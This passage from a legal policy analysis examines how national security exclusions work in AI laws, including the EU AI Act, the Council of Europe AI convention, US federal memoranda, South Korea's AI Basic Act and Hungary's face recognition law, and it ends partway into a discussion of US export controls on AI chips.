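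A certificate makes a named minister responsible and gives the tribunal a document to examine. The Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, must publish a record of each certificate, although the minister can keep the text secret. But an appellant has to show that the minister acted without reasonable grounds, whereas Austria had to prove that its measure was necessary. People may also never learn that a certificate affects them, and an organisation can rely on the exemption without a certificate.

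An AI law could use certificates for systems that a ministry wants to keep out of a public register. A certificate that covered "all systems used for security" would be too broad, like the one in Baker's case. One that named a single system and an expiry date would be easier to review, but an adversary could learn more from it if it were public.

### Whether strict review needs a union

One could object that this model works only because EU members share a court they trust. Each state nominates one of the court's judges, and the court can fine governments that ignore its rulings. The WTO appoints a new panel for each dispute, and the complainant may be the country the security measure is meant to guard against. The United States would not give a panel its intelligence about Chinese AI companies if China were the other party.

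That objection is convincing for treaties between rivals, but much less so for national AI laws. In *ZZ*, the Court of Justice explained the law but did not examine the secret evidence, which was left to British judges. Governments therefore had to trust their own courts with secrets, as they already do in terrorism and espionage cases. Britain has since left the EU and still holds closed hearings, as the Apple case shows.

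EU membership does not guarantee compliance either. Matevžič's organisation has spent seven years contesting Hungary's use of secret evidence. After *La Quadrature du Net*, the French government asked the country's highest administrative court to disregard the ruling as beyond the EU's powers. The court declined in 2021, but found that the threat of terrorism justified general retention.

States that would never accept a common court could still agree to provide independent review at home, by judges who can see the secret file and must publish at least an outline of their reasons. The evidence would stay in the country, and other governments could ask whether the review had taken place. Such an agreement would do little to restrain a government that controls its own judges.

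## The national security exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, leaves national security to the member states without requiring them to provide independent review. The Act bans some practices outright, including social scoring and most live face recognition by police in public places. It requires testing, documentation and registration for systems it classes as high-risk. These duties fall on providers, who develop a system and market it or put it into service, and on deployers, who use it. Article 2(3) exempts systems from all these rules when their purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security.

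### Purpose matters, not the institution

Under Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not affect the member states' powers over national security. It also exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as companies or agencies market them, put them into service or use them "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes.

Because of the words "where and in so far", the exclusion applies to specific activities rather than to a system throughout its life. The sale of a system may fall outside the Act while a later use falls inside it, or the other way round.

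The word "exclusively" keeps products with mixed purposes inside the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that offers face recognition for both policing and national security. The company must comply with the Act as a provider (paragraph 25). But if an intelligence agency buys the product, the Act does not cover the agency's use of it for national security (paragraph 26).

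The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor that gathers intelligence for a security service is exempt from the Act, as is the service itself. By the same logic, an intelligence service that helped the police find burglars would have to follow the Act. The Act still covers the EU's own security agencies, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex (28).

The recitals, which are numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, guide its interpretation but create no rules. *Recital 24*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains what happens when a system's purpose changes. If an army lends a surveillance system to the police, even temporarily, the system comes under the Act, and the police must ensure it complies. But a security service can use a commercial system, modified or not, without following the Act.

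The Act normally applies to a provider or deployer outside the EU if someone uses the system's output inside the EU. Article 2(3) also makes an exception when that output is used there only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European intelligence service can therefore receive face matches from a partner's system outside the EU without bringing that system under the Act.

| Situation | Supplier | User |
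|---|---|---|
| A company builds a system only for an intelligence service | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| A company sells one system to the police and an intelligence service | Must comply | Police must comply; the intelligence service is outside the Act |
| An intelligence service adapts an ordinary commercial system | Must comply for the commercial product | Outside the Act |
| An army lends its own system to the police | Outside the Act while the purpose was military | Police must make sure the system complies |
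| A foreign agency sends results to an EU intelligence service | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |

The text is less clear about a single use with two purposes. Suppose a security service films a crowd both to look for a known terrorist and to give the police a list of people with unpaid fines. "In so far" suggests splitting the use, as the *Devas* tribunal split India's radio spectrum, while "exclusively" suggests that the police purpose brings the whole use under the Act. The recital requires a supplier of a mixed product to make the whole product comply, but it lets a security service keep its own use outside the Act. A court would therefore probably apply the Act to the search for unpaid fines but not to the search for the terrorist, even though both use the same cameras and software.

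### The line between national security and policing

The scope of the exclusion depends on how "national security" is defined. The guidelines use the Court of Justice's definition from *La Quadrature du Net*, which centres on threats that could seriously destabilise a country. Under the guidelines, national security does not cover road safety or the organisation of the courts (23). Police work, including the prevention of threats to public security, remains covered by the Act (27).

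Preventing terrorism can be either national security or law enforcement work. Terrorism is the Court's standard example of a threat to national security, but the Act also lets police use live face recognition to prevent a terrorist attack. The police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and normally get approval from a court or an independent authority. They must also register the system and notify the authorities of each use. The Act requires none of this when an intelligence service uses the same technology for the same purpose. A government that finds the police procedure inconvenient therefore has a reason to give the job to its intelligence service.

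*When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes a 2024 French surveillance law that authorises an experimental algorithm to look for signs of foreign interference. The French parliament's intelligence committee called such interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat". Even if it is accurate, that description fits the Court's definition of national security badly, because the Court treats general and permanent risks as a matter of public security. A government therefore weakens its claim to the exclusion the more it stresses that a danger is permanent.

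### How national security entered the text

The European Commission's 2021 draft excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, added the national security exclusion. In *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties organisation based in The Hague, traces the addition to a compromise text from Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021. ECNL proposed an amendment to limit the exclusion. The Council, the Parliament and the Commission agreed the final wording in the last stage of negotiations.

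France led the governments that wanted more leeway for security agencies, according to Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*. The article summarises an investigation by the journalists' group Investigate Europe, which analysed more than 100 documents, including records of meetings between the governments' ambassadors. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France. Much of this campaign concerned the bans on police use of AI, which the governments also weakened, so the list does not show how strongly each of them felt about Article 2(3).

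Recital 24 justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. It also treats international law as the better framework for weapons and other military AI. For intelligence work, it cites the agencies' operational needs and the national laws that already govern their work.

The argument from competence explains why governments wanted the exclusion, but it does not show that it had to be this broad. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan points out that the treaty does not require a complete exclusion and that states must still respect proportionality. The Court's data retention rulings support this, because they apply EU law to measures governments take for national security. Still, the EU's legislators are free to leave more to the states than the treaty requires.

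The argument for excluding military uses is stronger. An army in combat must already follow the law of armed conflict, and a regulation about products on the European market is poorly suited to deciding when a drone may fire. But the law of armed conflict offers little protection to people whose own intelligence service monitors them at a peaceful march. They depend on national surveillance law, which varies greatly between member states.

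The need for secrecy justifies keeping a system out of a public register, but it is a weaker reason to drop the accuracy tests, which staff with security clearance could run inside the agency. The Act already takes this approach with the police, who must follow the rules for high-risk systems but need not tell the public which ones they use. ECNL criticised this lack of disclosure in an assessment reported in Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*. Its larger complaint was that the Act gives national security a "blanket exemption", which a government could cite to introduce mass biometric surveillance that the Act otherwise bans.

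### What happens when a government relies on the exclusion

Article 2(3) sets out no procedure for invoking the exclusion. A ministry that decides its system serves national security does not have to record its reasons or notify the Commission, a regulator or the people the system affects. A British national security certificate names a minister and can be quashed by a tribunal, but under the AI Act there may be no document to challenge.

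National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can still ask whether a system falls outside it. They can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of the Act's bans on certain AI practices, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But nobody has to register an excluded system, so an authority may never learn of it. If it does, the agency using the system can dispute the authority's right to see any documents. A court must then decide whether the authority has power over the system before the authority can collect the evidence needed to answer that question.

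The authority may find it easier to start with the supplier. A company that sells the same product to a police force and an intelligence service has to comply with the Act, so the authority can demand the company's technical documents without entering the intelligence service. These documents can show that the product was never exclusively for national security, but they will not show how the service uses it.

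The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state before the Court of Justice. A person who suspects that a system has scanned them can sue in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice what Article 2(3) means. Only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, so the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Organisations have limited rights to sue on people's behalf. According to ECNL, a group could complain on behalf of consumers harmed by credit scoring, but not protesters harmed by biometric surveillance in the street.

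Prabu and Wisniak of ECNL recommend that civil society groups work with investigative journalists to uncover such systems and challenge misuse of the exclusion in court. Their best example is from Spain, where the civil society group Civio asked in 2018 for the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who receives help with electricity bills. The government refused on grounds of national security. In 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court rejected that justification and ordered the government to give Civio access.

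The dispute did not arise under the AI Act, but it shows how far officials may stretch the term "national security", since a discount on electricity has nothing to do with the survival of the state. A challenge can also be slow. Civio waited seven years, even with the advantage of knowing that BOSCO existed. In Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, the equality commissioner asked to see an algorithm used in social services, and the government refused on the same grounds. An EU government could make the same argument once the rules for high-risk systems apply.

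### Private suppliers and the Court's case law

Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as exempting only governmental activity, and objects to the Act's words "regardless of the type of entity" because they extend the exclusion to companies. Vogiatzoglou adds that the Court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above ordinary legislation, and would therefore override the Act.

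The governments first proposed almost the same text in 2021, for a new regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. The Court had recently ruled against their data retention laws, which gave them reason to want such wording. Vogiatzoglou presents the AI Act as the next step in a long contest between the governments and the Court.

However, the Court was interpreting a directive that already applied to telecoms companies. It did not hold that the EU must regulate every company that works for an intelligence service. The Parliament and the Council could have chosen not to pass an AI law, and the ruling does not obviously prevent them from passing one with a narrower scope.

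The guidelines quote a related judgment, *Privacy International*, which held that a national measure protecting national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". But Article 2(3) is itself EU law, so a state that meets its conditions is using a limit the legislators wrote into the Act. France and Britain, by contrast, had asked the Court to place their laws outside a directive that covered them.

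Given this reply, the Court is unlikely to strike down the exclusion, but governments remain subject to review. The Court interprets exceptions to EU law strictly, and it can itself decide what "exclusively" and "national security" mean. It could hold that a company with an obvious civilian market is not supplying a system exclusively for security, even if its contract with the intelligence service states that it is. The words "regardless of the type of entity" would remain valid but cover fewer suppliers.

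Vogiatzoglou also doubts that companies will make much use of the exclusion. Useful AI tends to start in the commercial market, and a developer that wanted to avoid the Act would have to build a separate version for security customers, which might not be profitable.

That is plausible for suppliers, but it doesn't limit the agencies. Under Recital 24, a company can sell the same compliant product to everyone, and an intelligence service can then use it without meeting the Act's duties for deployers. The Act doesn't require anyone to check whether the service uses the product to monitor a border crossing or a trade union meeting.

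### The EU laws that still apply

EU data protection law may still apply to an intelligence service that is exempt from the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers the police, also exclude national security activities. But the Court has restricted those exclusions, and Vogiatzoglou argues that EU law applies if the personal data came from a private company or a police force. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights then applies as well.

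If a security service obtains a year of recordings from a supermarket chain and runs face recognition on them, the AI Act doesn't cover the service's use of the software. The supermarket still needs a legal basis under the GDPR to hand over the recordings, and a court can ask whether an order to hand them over was proportionate. If the service films the street with its own cameras and matches the faces on its own computers, EU data protection law probably does not apply. That law also does not apply to a system that handles no personal data, such as one that searches for weaknesses in software.

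Member states also remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exclusion for national security. Someone who has exhausted their remedies in the national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. These laws protect the people whose data a system uses, but they do not replace the AI Act's technical requirements. For example, a judge might find that a watchlist violated someone's privacy without learning how often the software mistakes one face for another.

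The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It changed other parts of Article 2 but left the national security exclusion unchanged. It also restated that EU rules on personal data, privacy and confidential communications still apply. It delayed the main duties for many high-risk systems, including those for biometrics and law enforcement, from August 2026 to December 2027.

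### Hungary's face recognition law

Hungary is a real case of face recognition aimed at demonstrators. On 18 March 2025 its parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, passed a law against assemblies that depict or promote homosexuality in breach of the country's child protection rules, mainly targeting the Budapest Pride march. The law made taking part in a banned march an infraction, a minor offence with a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*.

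The same law let the police use face recognition for every infraction, whereas before they could use it only for crimes and for infractions punishable by detention. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, explains how the matching works. A state forensic institute keeps a register of biometric templates, digital descriptions of faces made from the photographs in identity cards, passports and driving licences. In the standard procedure, the institute's experts compare an image with the register, and two of them must independently agree on a match. For infractions, the police can connect to the system directly, get the five closest matches and decide which of these may be the suspect.

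Whether this breaches the AI Act depends largely on timing. The ban covers only "real-time" identification, which under the Commission's guidelines excludes identification after a significant delay. A delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the police filmed them. EDRi argues from the wording of Hungarian law that the police can film a marcher, send the image and receive a name during the march. It filed a freedom of information request to find out what the police actually do.

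If the police wait until the march is over to use the system, it counts only as high-risk. The Act's duties for such systems will not apply until December 2027, so for now the Act would do little to restrict this use.

Hungary might also argue that an infraction is not a crime, so the police are not acting for "law enforcement" as the Act defines it. EDRi replies that the European courts look at the nature of an offence and its penalty, whatever national law calls it. Organising a banned assembly is in any case a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to one year in prison, and cameras used to find the organisers also capture everyone else.

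Hungary had not invoked the national security exclusion when Prabu and Wisniak reviewed the case in February 2026. It had little need to, because two other arguments were available. A later claim about national security would also have contradicted the law's stated purpose, which is the protection of children according to the official text in Magyar Közlöny, *2025. évi III. törvény* (2025), and a parade does not threaten to destabilise the state. A government could avoid this difficulty by giving the cameras to an intelligence service and citing foreign interference from the start.

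The Commission criticised the law but was slow to act on the face recognition. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in 2025 that it would not hesitate to take measures to uphold EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that the Commission also said the law's legality under the AI Act would depend on whether police used live or retrospective recognition.

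In September 2025, before a march in the city of Pécs, ECNL and two partner organisations asked the Commission to start infringement proceedings and seek an interim order from the Court. Their appeal, *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), said that calling participation an infraction did not exempt Hungary from EU law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced enforcement action over any of the Act's bans a year after they took effect. People saw face recognition vans at the 2025 marches in Budapest and Pécs, according to ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, although 200,000 to 300,000 people still marched in Budapest.

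Hungary's highest court, the Kúria, upheld the police ban on the Pécs march. But on 21 April 2026, in an older case against the child protection law itself, the Court of Justice held that the law breached EU law, including the treaty article on the EU's founding values (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok*, 2026). The ruling undermined the reason for banning the marches but did not settle whether the police may scan the marchers.

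Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May. The police accepted that year's Budapest march, though the 2025 provisions were still in force when HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported on the preparations in June. On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBT provisions from the child protection law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026).

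The ban on assemblies refers to those provisions, so it should lose its main target. The police's power to use face recognition comes from a separate 2015 law, so ending the ban on Pride does not by itself narrow it. The 2025 law extended that power to infractions as minor as jaywalking. In June the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and other groups asked parliament to restore the 2015 law's earlier limits and then hold a public consultation on which offences justify the technology.

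## Security exclusions in other AI laws and in the Council of Europe convention

A security service that falls outside the EU's AI Act has no AI-specific rules to follow unless its own country has written some. In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and includes the Strasbourg court, adopted the first binding treaty on AI. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is meant to fill that gap with a condition. States that join must ensure that AI activities, from a system's design to its retirement, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 sets the convention's scope and treats national security and national defence differently.

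A state may choose not to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must still comply with international law and respect the country's democratic institutions and processes. The convention excludes national defence automatically and without conditions. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) traces the defence exclusion to its founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work, and adds that international law still covers military AI.

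The words "related to" make the convention's national security option wider than the AI Act's exclusion, which applies only to systems that serve security purposes "exclusively". Paragraph 32 of the explanatory report narrows the option somewhat by applying it only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security, so the convention still covers the civilian uses of a dual-use system. The convention also covers ordinary police work, but only where national security interests "are not at stake".

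That last phrase could matter a great deal. If the police use face recognition after a demonstration to find people who broke shop windows, this is law enforcement under the AI Act. Under the convention, the government could let the police keep running the cameras and argue that foreign agents had organised the demonstration, so national security was at stake.

### Can anyone enforce the condition?

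According to paragraph 32, the condition requires a security activity that interferes with human rights to have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. These requirements resemble the necessity review that European courts carry out, but they apply only as far as the state's existing treaties impose them, since the drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations (paragraph 13). A complainant must therefore rely on other law, and the condition's strength depends on which treaties the state has accepted.

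Other law gives strong protection in European states, because the European Convention on Human Rights also covers national security. But people there could rely on it before the AI convention existed. The European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States or Uruguay, which have all signed the AI convention. The AI convention's explanatory report mentions other human rights treaties that might apply to such countries, including the American Convention on Human Rights, which the United States has never ratified.

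Respect for democratic institutions is an even weaker standard. The Council of Europe explains that it means respect for those institutions "as provided for in their domestic legislation", as long as that legislation complies with international law. The standard would therefore require little of a country whose parliament has little power to supervise its intelligence service.

The convention also leaves unclear what happens to a state that breaks the condition. If compliance with international law is a precondition, the state loses the option, and the convention's rules on remedies and risk management apply in full to the activity. If it is a separate duty, the state has broken that duty but keeps the option, much as France kept its security exception against Djibouti after failing to give reasons. The explanatory report supports the second reading. It says security activities "must nevertheless"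 follow international law, which suggests that the duty continues after the convention no longer applies. But the report is not an authoritative interpretation, so a party could still argue for the stricter first reading.

A party to the Council of Europe convention that wanted to challenge another government's use of the national security option would first have to know that the government had used it. Article 3 requires each party to declare how it will deal with risks from private companies, and the Council of Europe's Secretary General sends the declaration to the other parties. The explanatory report justifies this requirement by citing legal certainty and transparency, but it describes no such declaration for national security. Secrecy is a weak explanation for the omission, because a general notice that a government does not apply the convention to its intelligence service would reveal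 almost nothing to an adversary. Even if governments gave notice, the parties would discuss the matter at a conference of governments, since the convention has no court of its own.

The convention is not yet binding on anyone. It takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including three Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three of the Council's member states and at least one more signatory must still ratify, and the treaty cannot take effect before 2027.

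When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act. The declaration does not cover companies that the Act excludes, so the Act's security exclusion will largely determine how the convention affects European suppliers.

### Where American and Korean rules draw the line

The convention's option depends on the activity, while the exclusion in American federal rules depends on the computer system. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set the current rules for federal agencies' own AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The rules exclude any AI that forms part of a "National Security System".

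Federal information security law defines a national security system mainly by its function. The definition includes systems used for intelligence, for commanding military forces or as part of a weapon, and excludes routine business software such as payroll. It also includes any system that an agency protects at all times under the rules for classified information, so agencies can influence the boundary by deciding what to classify.

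The exclusion frees an agency from several duties under M-25-21. The memorandum requires agencies to inventory their AI uses every year and apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose deployment could have significant effects. Agencies also need a plan to stop using a high-impact system that performs badly. If an agency waives a safeguard, it must publicly report the waiver and justify it, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Hunton also notes that OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI exempts components of national security systems.

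Because the test is how an agency uses the AI, M-25-21 can apply to one use of a model and not to another. An agency that uses a language model to sort benefit claims must follow the memorandum for that use, but not when it builds the same model into a system for translating intercepted messages. Similarly, in enforcement, the memorandum applies when officials use a company's AI tool to investigate someone else, but not when they examine the tool itself to see whether it breaks the law.

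Some of M-25-21's duties also depend on which agency is involved. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish an AI strategy, regardless of what their AI systems do. This exclusion covers ordinary office software, for which the security argument is much weaker than for a targeting system.

M-25-21 excludes national security systems in one sentence and a footnote, and neither provides a way to contest an agency's classification. The memorandum also states that it governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public, so the exclusion does not deprive anyone of a claim in court. It does deprive the public of information, because agencies need not list an excluded system in the inventory or include its waivers in a published report.

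South Korea's AI Basic Act does not apply to AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security "as prescribed by Presidential Decree". Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that parliament thereby let the government decide how far the statute reaches. They found no other case in which a subordinate rule had so much effect among the 101 AI laws, guidelines and strategies they examined.

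A decree's clear advantage over the American approach is that the government has to describe the excluded systems in general terms and in advance, so a ministry cannot invent a category after someone complains. A court can also compare a disputed system with the published text. But the government can rewrite the decree without asking parliament, and may do so just when the text becomes inconvenient.

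The Korean exclusion is also narrower than the European one in one respect. If "developed and used solely" requires both, a commercial model that an intelligence service later adopts would stay under the Korean Act, because it wasn't developed solely for security. The EU AI Act would exempt that use. The difference will matter more as security services buy general-purpose models instead of commissioning their own.

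### The rules that apply instead

An exclusion does less damage if other rules cover the excluded uses. The United States made the most developed attempt at this in October 2024, when President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). It set out how agencies should use AI, especially in national security systems, while protecting human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. A classified annex dealt with more sensitive matters, such as countering adversaries' use of AI.

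The White House published a companion framework on the same day. It banned certain uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and required agencies to assess and test high-impact systems. The agencies were outside the civilian rules, but the framework gave them substitute duties, and the main ones were public.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the framework. In an accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House argued that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers.

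NSPM-11 did not contain a full set of replacement rules. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the director of OMB 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. The policy was to be as consistent as possible with the civilian rules in M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". A new classified annex and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons were due on the same date.

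In late 2026, M-25-21 governs federal AI outside national security systems, and the president's NSPM-11 governs AI inside them. Detailed duties depend on the policy and annex that NSPM-11 ordered and on each department's own rules. M-25-21 lists several of these rules, including the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy and the intelligence agencies' ethical principles. These predate NSM-25, so its repeal did not obviously remove them, but NSPM-11 required agencies to revise whatever did not fit the new policy.

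NSPM-11 requires agencies to test their AI and ensure that it is reliable and that people can control it. It also bars them from using AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The surveillance ban covers only what the law already forbids, so its effect depends on who decides what is lawful.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, raises this problem in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen asks whether the AI developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should draw the line, and finds that the memorandum, NSPM-11, leaves the question open. In practice the executive branch will decide first, because NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for following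 the law, and under its final section nobody can enforce it against the government in court. A person who suspects unlawful monitoring would therefore have to rely on the Constitution or a surveillance statute.

Opinions differ on how much the change from NSM-25 to NSPM-11 matters. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that NSPM-11 "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and the other contributor to the think tank's article, thinks the policies that affect security agencies have stayed the same more than they have changed. He welcomes the emphasis on human responsibility, also found in NSM-25, but doubts that people will trust this White House to act on it.

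Horowitz is right that the two memoranda have similar principles, but the loss of the framework probably matters more. An inspector can check an agency against a published list of forbidden uses much more easily than against a general duty to respect civil liberties. The new policy could restore some of that detail if it follows M-25-21 closely. But a later president could remove it again unilaterally, so Nguyen wants Congress to write the safeguards into law.

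NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but the head of an agency can grant an exception for up to a year. The agency head must report the exception in writing to two senior White House advisers within 30 days. Security agencies can evidently work with written exceptions that expire. The same procedure could have limited the exclusion itself, but the memorandum does not apply it to the decision that an AI system belongs to national security and is therefore exempt from the civilian rules.

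### Exclusions in twenty jurisdictions

South Korea's exclusion is not unusual. Schwab and colleagues studied the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models, including Kenya, Peru, Japan and the EU. They report that security carve-outs comparable to the AI Act's "recur across the sample", but give no count.

The study excluded defence and national security, and so gives no count for them, because governments often regulate AI in those fields through unpublished documents. For civilian rules, it recorded 205 confirmed absences, each after a search of a country's laws and guidance found nothing. This method fails for security rules because an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the rules are secret or do not exist.

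Members of parliament and judges can have the same difficulty. When a minister tells parliament that "other rules apply" to an excluded system, those rules may be a strict internal code or a single page of principles. Without access to the document, nobody outside the government can tell which it is or whether an agency has broken it.

Governments have good reasons to hide some details of these rules. If an intelligence service published the score at which its software flags a bank transfer as suspicious, its targets would stay below that score. But publishing a duty to test a system before use, or to have a person check its matches, reveals nothing useful to an adversary. American practice suggests that governments can publish the duties and keep the details secret, since NSM-25 and NSPM-11 are both public documents for which the White House planned a classified annex.

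In many countries the exclusion has limited effect because there are few binding rules to be excluded from. Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own on general-purpose AI in the areas that Schwab and colleagues examined, which include risk assessment, testing and the reporting of serious incidents. Intelligence services there do not need an exemption from unenforceable guidance. That could change in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, where legislators are still considering bills with binding duties and can decide who will judge security claims before any dispute arises.

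The regimes below are ordered from least to most outside review of claimed exemptions. They include British data protection certificates, which are not an AI rule, as an example of a stronger check.

| Regime | Who first decides that the carve-out applies | Rules that apply instead | Outside review of that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| American national security systems | The agency | NSPM-11, department policies and a classified annex | None under the memoranda, which give the public no enforceable rights |
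| Council of Europe convention, national defence (not yet in force) | The government | Other international law and national law | No court under the convention; governments can raise the matter at their conference |
| Council of Europe convention, national security (not yet in force) | The government | Human rights treaties and national law | The same, though the Strasbourg court can review the activity itself in member states |
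| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The government, by general decree | Other national law, and any internal rules | A court can compare the system with the decree |
| EU AI Act | The supplier or the user | National law, and EU data protection law in some cases | National courts and the Court of Justice can interpret "exclusively" and "national security" |
| British data protection certificates | A minister, or the organisation if there is no certificate | The data protection rules that the exemption leaves in place | A tribunal can quash a certificate that the minister had no reasonable grounds to issue |

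## Export controls on AI chips and models

In export control, a government cites national security to restrict companies that could otherwise sell freely, rather than to escape a rule as in the laws described so far. It still matters who judges the claim, because if nobody can test it, a government can use a security power to raise money or to put pressure on a company it dislikes.

### How a chip or a model comes under control

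The main American statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies it through regulations on dual-use items, which have civilian and military uses. BIS gives each controlled item a classification number. An exporter checks that number against the destination to find out whether it needs a licence.

BIS can also restrict exports to particular customers through its Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that may not receive American items without a licence. BIS usually refuses these licences. The list has more than 600 entries, according to *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025). A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To add a company, it needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific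 facts, that the company acts against US national security or foreign policy. The regulations give examples of such conduct, but the committee can also act on other conduct, and its published notices often don't explain its decisions in detail.

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The rules also apply to some chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a company in Taiwan may need an American licence to ship a chip to Shanghai. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the controls to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

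BIS can also act faster by notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS does not have to consult anyone first or publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, often before it issued public restrictions.

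### Why courts rarely review these decisions

A company harmed by a federal agency can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A court can set aside an arbitrary decision, or a rule the agency made without inviting public comment. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from most of the APA, including its chapter on judicial review, with exceptions for certain enforcement proceedings.

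The exemption from public comment is easy to defend, because buyers could stockpile a chip while BIS was taking comments on a proposed ban. The risk of stockpiling does not justify excluding review after the ban takes effect.

A company can still claim that BIS violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers. The second kind of claim, called *ultra vires*, is much harder to win than an ordinary APA case because the company must show that the agency plainly exceeded a clear legal limit, not just that its decision was unreasonable.

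Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made this argument after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in July 2020 for alleged forced labour, which the company denied. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted jurisdiction over the company's appeal but refused to suspend the listing (MLex, *US appeals court rejects injunction in Changji Esquel Textile case*, 2022). According to Moloney, the court reasoned that ECRA does not mention human rights in this context but lets the Commerce Secretary take the actions needed to carry out the Act.

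In 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* ruling required judges to interpret unclear statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Moloney expects courts to keep upholding broad national security decisions by BIS, partly because those decisions depend on expert findings of fact. Another reason to expect little change is that the Court relied on a section of the APA that ECRA excludes. A judge hearing an *ultra vires* claim could still decide independently what "export" means, a question that became important in June 2026.

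### China's complaint and the likely breach

In December 2022 China complained to the WTO about the chip controls (DS615). It has revised the complaint several times, most recently in January 2025, but the case has not gone to a panel. The United States agreed to consultations but said that national security is a political matter that WTO dispute settlement cannot review.

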